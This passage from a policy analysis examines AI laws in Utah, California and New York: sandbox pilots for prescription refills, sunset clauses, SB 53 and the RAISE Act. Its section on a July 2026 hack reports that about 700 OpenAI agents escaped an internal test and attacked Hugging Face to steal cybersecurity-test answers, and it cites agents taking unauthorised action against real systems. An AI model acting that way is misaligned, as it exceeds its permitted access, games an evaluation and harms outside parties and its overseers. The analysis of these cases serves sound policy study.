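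According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ElizaChat agreement and the stakeholder talks both shaped House Bill 452, which offers all chatbot companies a similar exchange of safeguards for legal protection. Negotiating an agreement shows officials which rule is in the way and what safeguards a company will accept. That helps them write a workable law, but it does not show whether the safeguards protect anyone.

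MultiState highlights one requirement for the safety policy, that the chatbot should pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The comparison is sensible because a person in distress may have no perfect alternative. Checking whether a chatbot meets the requirement would take figures on harm among both chatbot users and people in therapy. Companies file their policies with the state's consumer protection division and don't have to publish them. House Bill 452 has no expiry date, so legislators would have to amend a permanent law to act on any later findings from ElizaChat.

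### The study behind the 2026 deepfake law

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2025 topic was provenance, or how people can tell whether a picture or recording is authentic. In *Policy Work*, the office reports that it examined which methods keep working in ordinary use. Only some marks survive a screenshot. The office warned that a state that mandates the wrong method "locks in a false sense of security".

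It credits this work with helping to inform House Bill 276 of 2026, which protects people against intimate deepfakes made without their consent and requires digital provenance information. The office's findings concerned how the technology performs, so they are more useful for choosing a rule than the opinions behind the chatbot law. But the office describes a study of technical methods, not a trial of a provenance rule. It also notes that engineers are still standardising watermarks and similar tools. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because they, too, depended on unfinished standards.

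### Prescription refills as a test

The sandbox's prescription pilots have produced more data. Under an agreement running from October 2025 to October 2026, software from the health company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions but could not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived state requirements for the pilot and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

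The pilots begin with close supervision, which the office reduces only if the software performs well. Under the agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews some psychiatric drugs, a doctor must check each of the first 250 requests before it goes to a pharmacy, and the doctor and the software must agree more than 98% of the time. Doctors check the next 1,000 requests after they go to a pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. After that, the company moves to random monthly samples, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

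In *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, Yesil (2026) reports that in the first Doctronic figures, reviewing doctors agreed with the software in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, that the software tended to be too cautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Without the comparison between doctors, it would be unclear whether 91% is good or bad.

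The rise from 91% to 97% is harder to interpret. If the second review covered only the cases where the first doctor disagreed, the figure could not have fallen. A fairer check would also include a sample of the cases where the first doctor agreed, since both the doctor and the software may have missed something.

Agreement is also a poor measure of rare harm, as the Legion thresholds show. A system that doctors would agree with only 97% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. The stages are therefore good at catching a system that is generally a little worse than required. But if a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 refills, the chance that the first 250 cases contain no such mistake is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Over all 1,250 cases it is still about 29%. Yesil makes the related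 point that agreement shows compliance with a protocol and does not prove that patients avoid harm over time.

The state has already tightened the Doctronic pilot. The company could originally apply for lighter supervision after filling 250 prescriptions in total, but it must now fill 250 within each group of drugs, so 240 refills of blood-pressure drugs and ten from another group would no longer be enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also removed two drugs from the list. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* does not give reasons for these changes but acknowledges that the medical board had raised concerns about supervision. Because the terms were in a contract, officials could change them within months instead of waiting for the legislature to amend a statute.

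Critics object that the state should have had better evidence before it let patients use the software. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in the journal JAMA Health Forum that credited the Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards but found limited evidence before deployment and unresolved questions about accountability. The office replies that gathering evidence is the main reason for these agreements. While a doctor checks every refill before it goes out, patients face little extra risk and the state gets data that a laboratory could not supply. The objection becomes much stronger once the software can send refills to a pharmacy by itself.

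The programme is growing quickly. One newer pilot lets software from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams, with two doctors checking every prescription at first. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more approvals in October 2026. The office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. The office had four staff members in late 2025, but it also relies on outside clinicians and the state's licensing division.

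### What legislators changed in 2026

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) sets out House Bill 320's changes to the sandbox rules, which took effect on 6 May 2026.

| | 2024 Act | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and outcomes | The office must set benchmarks with participants and assess outcomes | No such duty |
| Harm to consumers | Participants must report it immediately | Left to each agreement |
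| Audits | The office may add cybersecurity audits for riskier products | The office must audit every participant regularly |
| Extensions | One, of 12 months | Up to two, of 12 months each |
| Yearly report to legislators | Findings, participation and outcomes | The same, plus a list of agreements |

Legislators also created a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the office and an agency clarify how a law applies to a product without necessarily relaxing the law.

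Regular audits are an improvement, because New York City's experience shows how little a regulator finds when it waits for complaints. The longer three-year maximum also gives researchers more time to see uncommon harms.

Removing the benchmark duty makes it harder to judge whether an agreement succeeded, because a benchmark fixes in advance what counts as success. If an agreement requires a system to agree with doctors 95% of the time, 91% is a failure. Without a benchmark, the company and the office could both call 91% encouraging. So far the office's practice has been stricter than the statute. It has kept benchmarks in its health agreements, which it publishes, and it requires participants in its newer treatment pilots to report severe events within 24 hours. But a future director could drop these terms without asking the legislature, and an agreement outside health care might never contain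 them.

The longer agreements could also outlast the office that must audit them. A company that signs in December 2026 and receives both extensions could continue until December 2029, but the office closes in July 2027 unless legislators act. Every company with an agreement has a reason to lobby for renewal, whatever the results of the pilots. When the laboratory opened, one company working on mental health already hoped for a "better opportunity" to "shape policy", according to TechBuzz News.

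### Utah's record as evidence

The disclosure duties and the prescription pilots do very differently on the five conditions.

| Condition | Disclosure duties | Prescription pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The rules applied | Since May 2024, in narrower form since May 2025 | The state has relaxed its rules since October 2025 |
| Outsiders can observe compliance | Partly, because anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is AI | Partly, because the agreements are public but companies report to the office |
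| Somebody records an outcome | The law does not require it | Agreement with doctors, complaints and harm |
| There is a comparison | None | How often doctors agree with each other |
| Results came out before others legislated | No | Early figures only, in 2026 |

The pilots can eventually help answer the legal question of whether a doctor needs to approve each routine refill, but only if someone compares patients in the pilots with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. Because companies volunteer for the sandbox, the results may make the technology look better than it is, much as pilots in richer and more ambitious counties did for China's policies. The Utah pilots do not show whether the state's disclosure duties help consumers.

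Other states seem to have looked mainly at the text of Utah's laws. In December 2025 the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, which licenses mental health workers, gave its advisory committees a summary of other states' rules. *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main provisions of House Bill 452 and of laws in Illinois and Nevada, and reproduces the Illinois and Utah bills. Its summary of Utah mentions the office's staff and its 54 pages of guidance for therapists, but no results from ElizaChat.

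BABL AI's *Utah Launches First State-Backed Pilot Allowing Autonomous AI to Renew Prescriptions* reports that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming are exploring similar schemes. The article appeared just after the Doctronic pilot became public, so these states could be following Utah's example without having seen any findings.

According to the Kansas summary, Illinois and Nevada banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, while Utah allowed mental health chatbots under conditions. Researchers could compare people's access to support and the harm they suffer in these states.

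### How sunset clauses have worked elsewhere

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. The law gave state agencies closing dates, and legislators had to review each agency before renewing it. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them in 1990 and found that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies that closed were mostly small boards.

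Sunset clauses worked best where somebody had the job of carrying out the reviews. Texas created a Sunset Advisory Commission with a permanent staff in 1977, and most agencies come up for review about every 12 years. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies and changed many more. But even there an expiry date can become a bargaining tool. In 2017 the two chambers disagreed over unrelated bills and let a routine extension fail. The board that licenses doctors was among the agencies due to close, although almost nobody wanted that, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

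Expiring national security powers show how information can affect lawmakers' decisions about renewal. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, let the government demand business records. Congress extended it several times between 2009 and 2011 with little change. In 2013 the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The remaining power lapsed in 2020.

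Every one of these votes had a deadline, but the deadline led to serious reform only after the public knew what the government had been doing. Before 2013, most legislators and voters could not have judged how the power worked, because its main use was secret. The deadline still mattered in 2015, because opponents of the programme did not have to find time on the agenda for a repeal bill, and supporters had to seek their support to renew it.

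Tax law shows how expiry can encourage lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981 and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to return to Congress each time. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that temporary tax breaks suit politicians because lobbyists have to keep coming back with support and campaign money. Renewing the research credit became routine, and the votes were not a regular test of whether it increased research.

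These cases suggest that routine renewal is common, that real review usually needs staff or new information, and that an expiry date alone rarely removes a law with organised supporters. They don't give a reliable rate for each outcome, because the states reviewed agencies while Congress reviewed police powers and tax breaks, and because deciding what counts as a real review is partly a matter of judgement.

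### The scholars' case for temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made a more favourable case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Supporters of a temporary law have to assemble a majority to keep it, whereas opponents of an ordinary law have to assemble one to repeal it. Temporary laws also move power from agencies back to the legislature, since an agency that needs renewal has to answer legislators' questions. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well, because legislators can act on poor information and decide again when they have better information.

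AI fits that description, but the argument depends on lawmakers having better information by the second vote. Utah's first deadline came after one year, so the legislature had to act in early 2025, when the Act had applied for about ten months and the sandbox had one recent agreement. Legislators therefore had little evidence of whether the office was useful, though the vote could show them whether it was popular.

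In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. A sunset clause limits how long a rule lasts. Experimental legislation also limits whom the rule covers, so that evaluators can compare the people under it with everyone else. Utah's expiry date is a sunset clause for the office, while its sandbox agreements come closer to experimental legislation because they change the rules for only a few companies.

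Ranchordás defends both tools against the objection that they undermine legal certainty, provided lawmakers state their aims and evaluate the results. The objection has some force for businesses, because a company may hesitate to spend money complying with a law that could expire in two years. But a known date with a planned evaluation is easier to prepare for than sudden amendments such as Colorado's repeated postponements.

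### Expiry dates compared with review clauses

A review clause, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, requires an evaluation by a set date but does not end the law. A law can have both a review clause and a sunset clause.

| | Expiry with a required review | Expiry alone | Review clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Most expiring laws in Utah | Utah's AI Policy Act | The EU's AI Act |
| If legislators do nothing | The law ends | The law ends | The law continues |
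| Who has to act | Supporters | Supporters | Opponents |
| Main danger | A review that only justifies renewal | Renewal without looking, or accidental expiry | A report that nobody acts on |

A review clause is safer when a gap in the law would hurt people. If a rule protecting job applicants expired because two legislative chambers were in a dispute, applicants would lose protection for reasons unrelated to the rule. An expiry date is more useful when a law's supporters are well organised and its burdens fall on people who are not, because those people are unlikely to win a repeal. It also means that a bad law's beneficiaries cannot count on legislators' inattention to keep it in force.

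Neither tool creates data, so an evaluator who arrives in the fifth year of a law that nobody measured can report on staffing and costs but not on effects. The AI Policy Act does better than the "expiry alone" column suggests, because the office still has to report its findings and outcomes each year. The report due by 30 November 2026 is the last before legislators meet in early 2027, and the Doctronic pilot completed its first year in October. Legislators will therefore have a full year of refill data, which they did not have for any pilot in 2025, but no committee has to examine it before they vote.

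## California's law for frontier developers and the argument over acting before the evidence

Utah set up an office to gather evidence about AI, while California's law on the most capable models requires their developers to supply much of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies must publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law sets no safety standard. Starting on 1 January 2027, state agencies must report what they have learned. New York and Illinois passed similar laws before that date.

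### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

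| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large ones |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | Large ones |
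| Send the state summaries of the risks of using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large ones |

The framework explains how the company handles catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

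Companies decide what their frameworks promise. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

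Staff tips matter more as a result. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or their managers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

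Legislators also removed several features that would have produced evidence or kept the law up to date, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

| Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Companies describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" | Companies describe their approach |
| An independent auditor checks compliance every year from 2030 | No required audit |
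| The attorney general can update the definition of the models covered | A state department recommends changes and the legislature decides |

### What the state must publish

Three agencies must report every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must summarise reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage, which they could not do under New York City's law on hiring software.

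The incident reports, companies' summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from public records law. Outsiders will therefore depend on the agencies' summaries, which must be anonymous and aggregated. Since only a few companies train frontier models, an agency that received one or two reports could say little without revealing whose they were.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal where developers and the public can file reports. As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the first incident summary as due on 1 January 2027 and not yet filed. During the law's first year, legislators elsewhere could read the companies' frameworks and model reports but had no official incident figures.

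### The hack that nobody had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the hack that later prompted questions from the EU's AI Office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says OpenAI revealed five days later that agents built on two of its models had carried out the hack during an internal test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

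The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and its wording helps to explain this answer.

| Kind of incident | The July hack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), causing death or injury | No known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No sign of harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No known injuries |
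| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but the state did not treat it as one |

A duty to report would have changed little in this case, because the victim noticed the attack and OpenAI gave an explanation well within 15 days. Such a duty would matter more when no outsider notices. Schwab and colleagues mention that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 occasions in ten test runs when agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. That information also came from voluntary disclosure.

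After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

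Two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for a much stricter law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state-set standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state published these recommendations six weeks before the first official reports under the existing law were due.

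### Gaps in the incident rules

A few months before the hack, researchers had described the weakness it exposed. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a procedure with eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten documented cases. The procedure escalated five, marked two for a lower-level alert and discarded three. The researchers used the cases that were hard to classify to identify four gaps in California's law and the EU's AI Act.

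| Gap | California | EU | Practice in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has to come first | True of three of the four kinds of incident | True of nearly all serious incidents | Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization |
| Small related incidents don't add up | No provision for combining them | No working method for spotting patterns | EU financial firms must combine computer failures that share a cause |
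| Thresholds are hard to use | Precise but very high | Too vague to test, such as "serious harm" to health | EU finance rules use several measurable limits, such as 100,000 affected clients |
| Steady, widespread harm is not an "incident" | Not covered | Not covered | Banks track fraud losses and act when these exceed a set limit |

A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below California's limits. Another gap concerns harms such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would count as an incident, so Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report abnormal rises in the rate of such signs.

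California's law does better than the EU's in one respect, because its deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. Otherwise, its reporting duty is narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote the whistleblower chapter, which also covers theft of a model's weights that damages property, while the reporting duty covers such theft only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Gomez and colleagues applied their own procedure, not the two laws, to the ten cases, so their criticisms of the laws rest mainly on reading the texts. They acknowledge that other assessors might classify some cases differently. The July hack, which they could not have known about, supports their first criticism. They also explain that voluntary reporting won't fill the gap, because developers usually see a dangerous event before anyone else but have the least incentive to report it.

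Schwab and colleagues add that California's main categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. A combined count of Californian and European incidents would therefore mean little, even if both governments published their figures.

### New York adopts California's wording

Newsom's signing statement called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, although nobody had yet had to comply with it.

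New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

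| | New York, as first passed | New York, final | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Large developer | Depends on computing used | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Reportable incident | New York's own definition, based on harm to 100 people or $1 billion in damage | California's definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
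| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the penalties, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) traces how the definition of an incident changed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an important remaining difference from California's law: a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so the state could fill gaps without passing another statute.

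Illinois followed too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. By November 2025, members of Congress were discussing using California's law as a national standard, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against the idea that month. The table shows the number of months between each step and California's first official reports.

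| Step | Date | Months before the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| California signs its law | September 2025 | 15 |
| New York signs the RAISE Act | December 2025 | 12 |
| New York adopts California's wording | March 2026 | 9 |
| Illinois has a similar law in place | By October 2026 | At least 2 |
| California's officials propose stricter rules | November 2026 | 1½ |
| New York's law takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 0 |

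Hochul signed the RAISE Act before California's duties applied, and signed its amendments less than three months after those duties began. New York therefore learned from California's wording and the industry's response to it, but could not learn from the law's results.

### Whether matching laws help

Matching laws save companies money because a developer can use one framework and one set of definitions in both California and New York. They could also make the states' reports comparable, which would help if each state observed different events, as it does with road accidents. But the same few companies sell the same frontier models everywhere. If three incidents in 2027 were reportable in both states, each state would count the same three. Because California's summary will be anonymous, a reader might add the two figures and conclude that there had been six.

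Legislators would have learned more if New York had kept the definition in its original bill, because they could have compared the incidents that each state's wording caught. That definition covered episodes in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The July hack might have met that test. Now both statutes probably miss the same incidents unless New York's new office widens the rules. California's law also bars its own cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which removes another source of variation.

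Comparing states is of limited use here, though, because there is no unregulated version of a model to compare, as with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Too few developers fall just above and below the $500 million line for a reliable comparison between them. Figures from before 2026 would be the most useful comparison, but many companies already published frameworks voluntarily, so any effect of making them compulsory may be small.

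Judged by the first section's five conditions, California's law has done better at putting duties into force than at producing results. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether the company follows it. The official outcome measure will be a count of very rare events, available after two other states have legislated. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires public disclosure of individual incidents.

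### Laws that generate evidence

The case for this kind of law is that legislators can act before they know which safety rules work, as long as the first rules help them find out. Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), arguing that evidence should shape policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster, for instance through more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, gave the state similar advice in June 2025 and warned that early design choices tend to persist.

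The implementation guide *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which shares some authors with the California report, defends the law as a way to avoid having to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and then checks their claims. People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as a way to build evidence for later rules, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes disclosure because it leaves room to base rules on demonstrated risks.

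The first year gives this argument mixed support. The hack that changed officials' minds became public because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it, not through a report to the state. But the law gave legislators a specific definition to test against the hack, which a state with no law would have lacked, and within weeks they knew which clause had failed.

The verification in "trust but verify" was also weak, because legislators had dropped the audits. Newsom has since signed two bills that begin to address this. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

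Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices about implementation to influence how it manages risk for years. The state has been willing to reconsider so far, and within 14 months of the law's signing its officials proposed replacing the basic approach. Copying the law makes it slower to correct. Three legislatures now have similar laws, so if California alone widens its definition of an incident, companies will face the differences that New York's amendments were meant to avoid.

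### The danger of demanding proof first

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object to how people use the phrase "evidence-based policy". They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are familiar and simple to measure are easier to document. Companies also control much of the evidence. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries both called for more research to delay regulation.

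They distinguish rules that restrict what developers may do from process rules, such as requirements to document, disclose and allow outside scrutiny, and they list 15 objectives for process rules. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason for caution about restrictions but a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They largely agree with Bommasani and colleagues on this, and the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government should need before it goes beyond process rules.

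California's history partly supports their worry. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the 2025 law, had sponsored a stricter bill in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now calls choosing the narrower law a mistake. Two years after the veto, Newsom's officials were recommending shutdown powers and independent testing.

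After the veto, the governor still commissioned the California report and signed a new law a year later. It is also unclear whether the stricter law would have prevented the July hack. An outside auditor might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, or might have checked the company's paperwork and missed it, as New York City's audits often missed what mattered.

The hack was strong evidence that agents can escape a test and attack real systems, but much weaker evidence about which rule would stop them. Casper and colleagues are most persuasive about gathering evidence of the danger, since it makes little sense to wait for more escapes before requiring companies to report them. Legislators who prescribe a particular safety test also need evidence about whether it would prevent such attacks, which a list of incidents cannot supply.

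### When waiting has value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a precise case for delay in 1974, writing about the environment. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping options open has a value of its own. A government may therefore be right to wait even if acting now looks beneficial on average.

Suppose a rule lasts ten years and is equally likely to work or fail. It brings a net benefit of 12 a year if it works and a net loss of 8 a year if it fails.

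| Choice | If the rule works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to repeal | 10 × 12 = 120 | 10 × −8 = −80 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, then decide | 9 × 12 = 108 | 0 | 54 |
| Adopt now, learn the answer in a year, repeal if it fails | 120 | −8 | 56 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 108 | 9 × −8 = −72 | 18 |

The value of waiting depends on how hard the rule is to undo and whether somebody is producing the missing evidence. Waiting is much better than adopting a rule that nobody can repeal, but slightly worse than adopting one that legislators can drop after a year. It is worst of all if no information arrives in the meantime.

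The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Firms cannot recover the money they sink into compliance, which favours delay, but some environmental damage cannot be repaired, which favours early action.

California's 2025 law was easy to undo because it mostly required companies to publish and report, and the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Waiting would also have produced little information, because companies held most of it. By this reasoning, California was right not to wait.

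The November proposals are harder to reverse, because mandatory standards and independent testing would create new agencies, contracts and firms with an interest in keeping them. Waiting could therefore be worth more, but only if it brings relevant evidence, and the January reports will probably contain little about incidents like the July hack. An emergency shutdown power differs because the state would use it rarely, could repeal it easily and would need it most when the harm could not be undone.

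New York had a better reason to wait than California. Its duties start in January 2027, so signing the final text in autumn 2026 instead of March would not have delayed protection. A later text could have taken account of the July hack. Companies would have had less notice, but that is a modest drawback when most of the duties match those they already have in California.

### Who pays for the first trial

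If waiting lets a state learn from others, every state has a reason to let another go first. The first state has to deal with drafting mistakes, lawsuits and companies' complaints, while the others can learn from its experience without facing those problems. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that this free-rider problem would lead state governments to experiment too little.

Suppose a trial of a new law costs the first state 10, and the lesson is worth 4 to each of five states, including the first. The lesson is worth 20 in total, twice the cost of the trial, but the first state loses 6. If each state considers only its own gains and losses, none will run the trial. If they split the cost, each pays 2 for a lesson worth 4.

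Frontier AI laws have not followed this pattern. California went first without any promise of help, and New York and Illinois legislated without waiting. Politicians get credit for passing a law, and Newsom promoted California's role as a leader. Many of the companies are also based in California, so it has more reason than most states to regulate them and more knowledge of how they work.

Free riding better explains why so few governments measure results. A governor can announce a law the day it is signed, but an evaluation takes years, costs money and may embarrass the people who commissioned it. Most of its benefit goes to other governments, so no state has an obvious reason to pay for more measurement than it needs itself.

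Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), show that the problem can also affect which policies states choose. In their model, states pick policies unlike their neighbours' to stop the neighbours benefiting for free, so one state's lessons transfer badly to others. They suggest letting states experiment and having the central government harmonise the rules afterwards, since states will then compete to have their policy chosen.

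New York moved closer to California, the opposite of what this model predicts, before the experiment had produced a result. A federal law based on California's would repeat the mistake nationally. The similar texts do let the states share costs, because one evaluation could serve several governments. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois jointly called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They could also jointly pay for a study of whether companies follow their published frameworks, since no state could keep the findings to itself.

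## How to write an AI law whose effects can be measured

Governments usually estimate the costs and benefits of a rule before it applies, when they know least about it, and many never check the estimate. *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (Greenstone, 2009) gives the catalytic converter as an example. In the 1970s critics said it would add as much as $300 to the price of an American car, and manufacturers predicted that fuel economy would fall by up to 20%. The converter cost about $165, and the first model to carry one used less fuel than its predecessor. Colorado's legislators had only forecasts of this kind when they replaced their AI Act.

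The earlier calculation showed that a rule legislators can repeal may be worth adopting without waiting. *Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin, 2008) goes further and argues that such a rule can be worth trying even if it looks slightly worse than the present one. Suppose the present rule brings benefits of 50 a year, or 500 over ten years. A new rule has a 40% chance of bringing 120 a year and otherwise brings nothing, so its average is 48 a year. If the legislature tries the new rule, measures the result after a year and returns to the old rule if the new one has failed, the ten-year total is 1,200 if the new rule works and 450 if it doesn't, which averages 750. If nobody measures the result and the new rule stays whatever happens, the average is 480, which is less than the present rule would bring.

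### Name the outcome

A statute can state what it is supposed to change and how officials will measure the change. In 2003 Congress ordered trials of programmes for chronically ill patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people. The statute required the trials to be randomised, so that chance decided which patients got the new treatment (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, *Randomizing Law*, 2011). One trial tested whether telephone calls from nurses would reduce the cost of caring for high-risk patients. The savings did not cover the programme's fees, and Medicare ended it.

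A law on hiring software could name the share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects as the outcome to measure. The regulator could estimate it by having experienced recruiters re-examine a random sample of rejections without knowing what the software decided.

Legislators often disagree about what a law is for, and Abramowicz and colleagues accept that no trial can settle a conflict of values. But many disputes about AI rules are partly factual, such as whether audits reduce wrongful rejections and what they cost. A statute can name both as outcomes to measure. Legislators who make opposite predictions may agree to a trial more easily than to a permanent rule, because each side expects the results to prove it right.

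### Record it before the law starts

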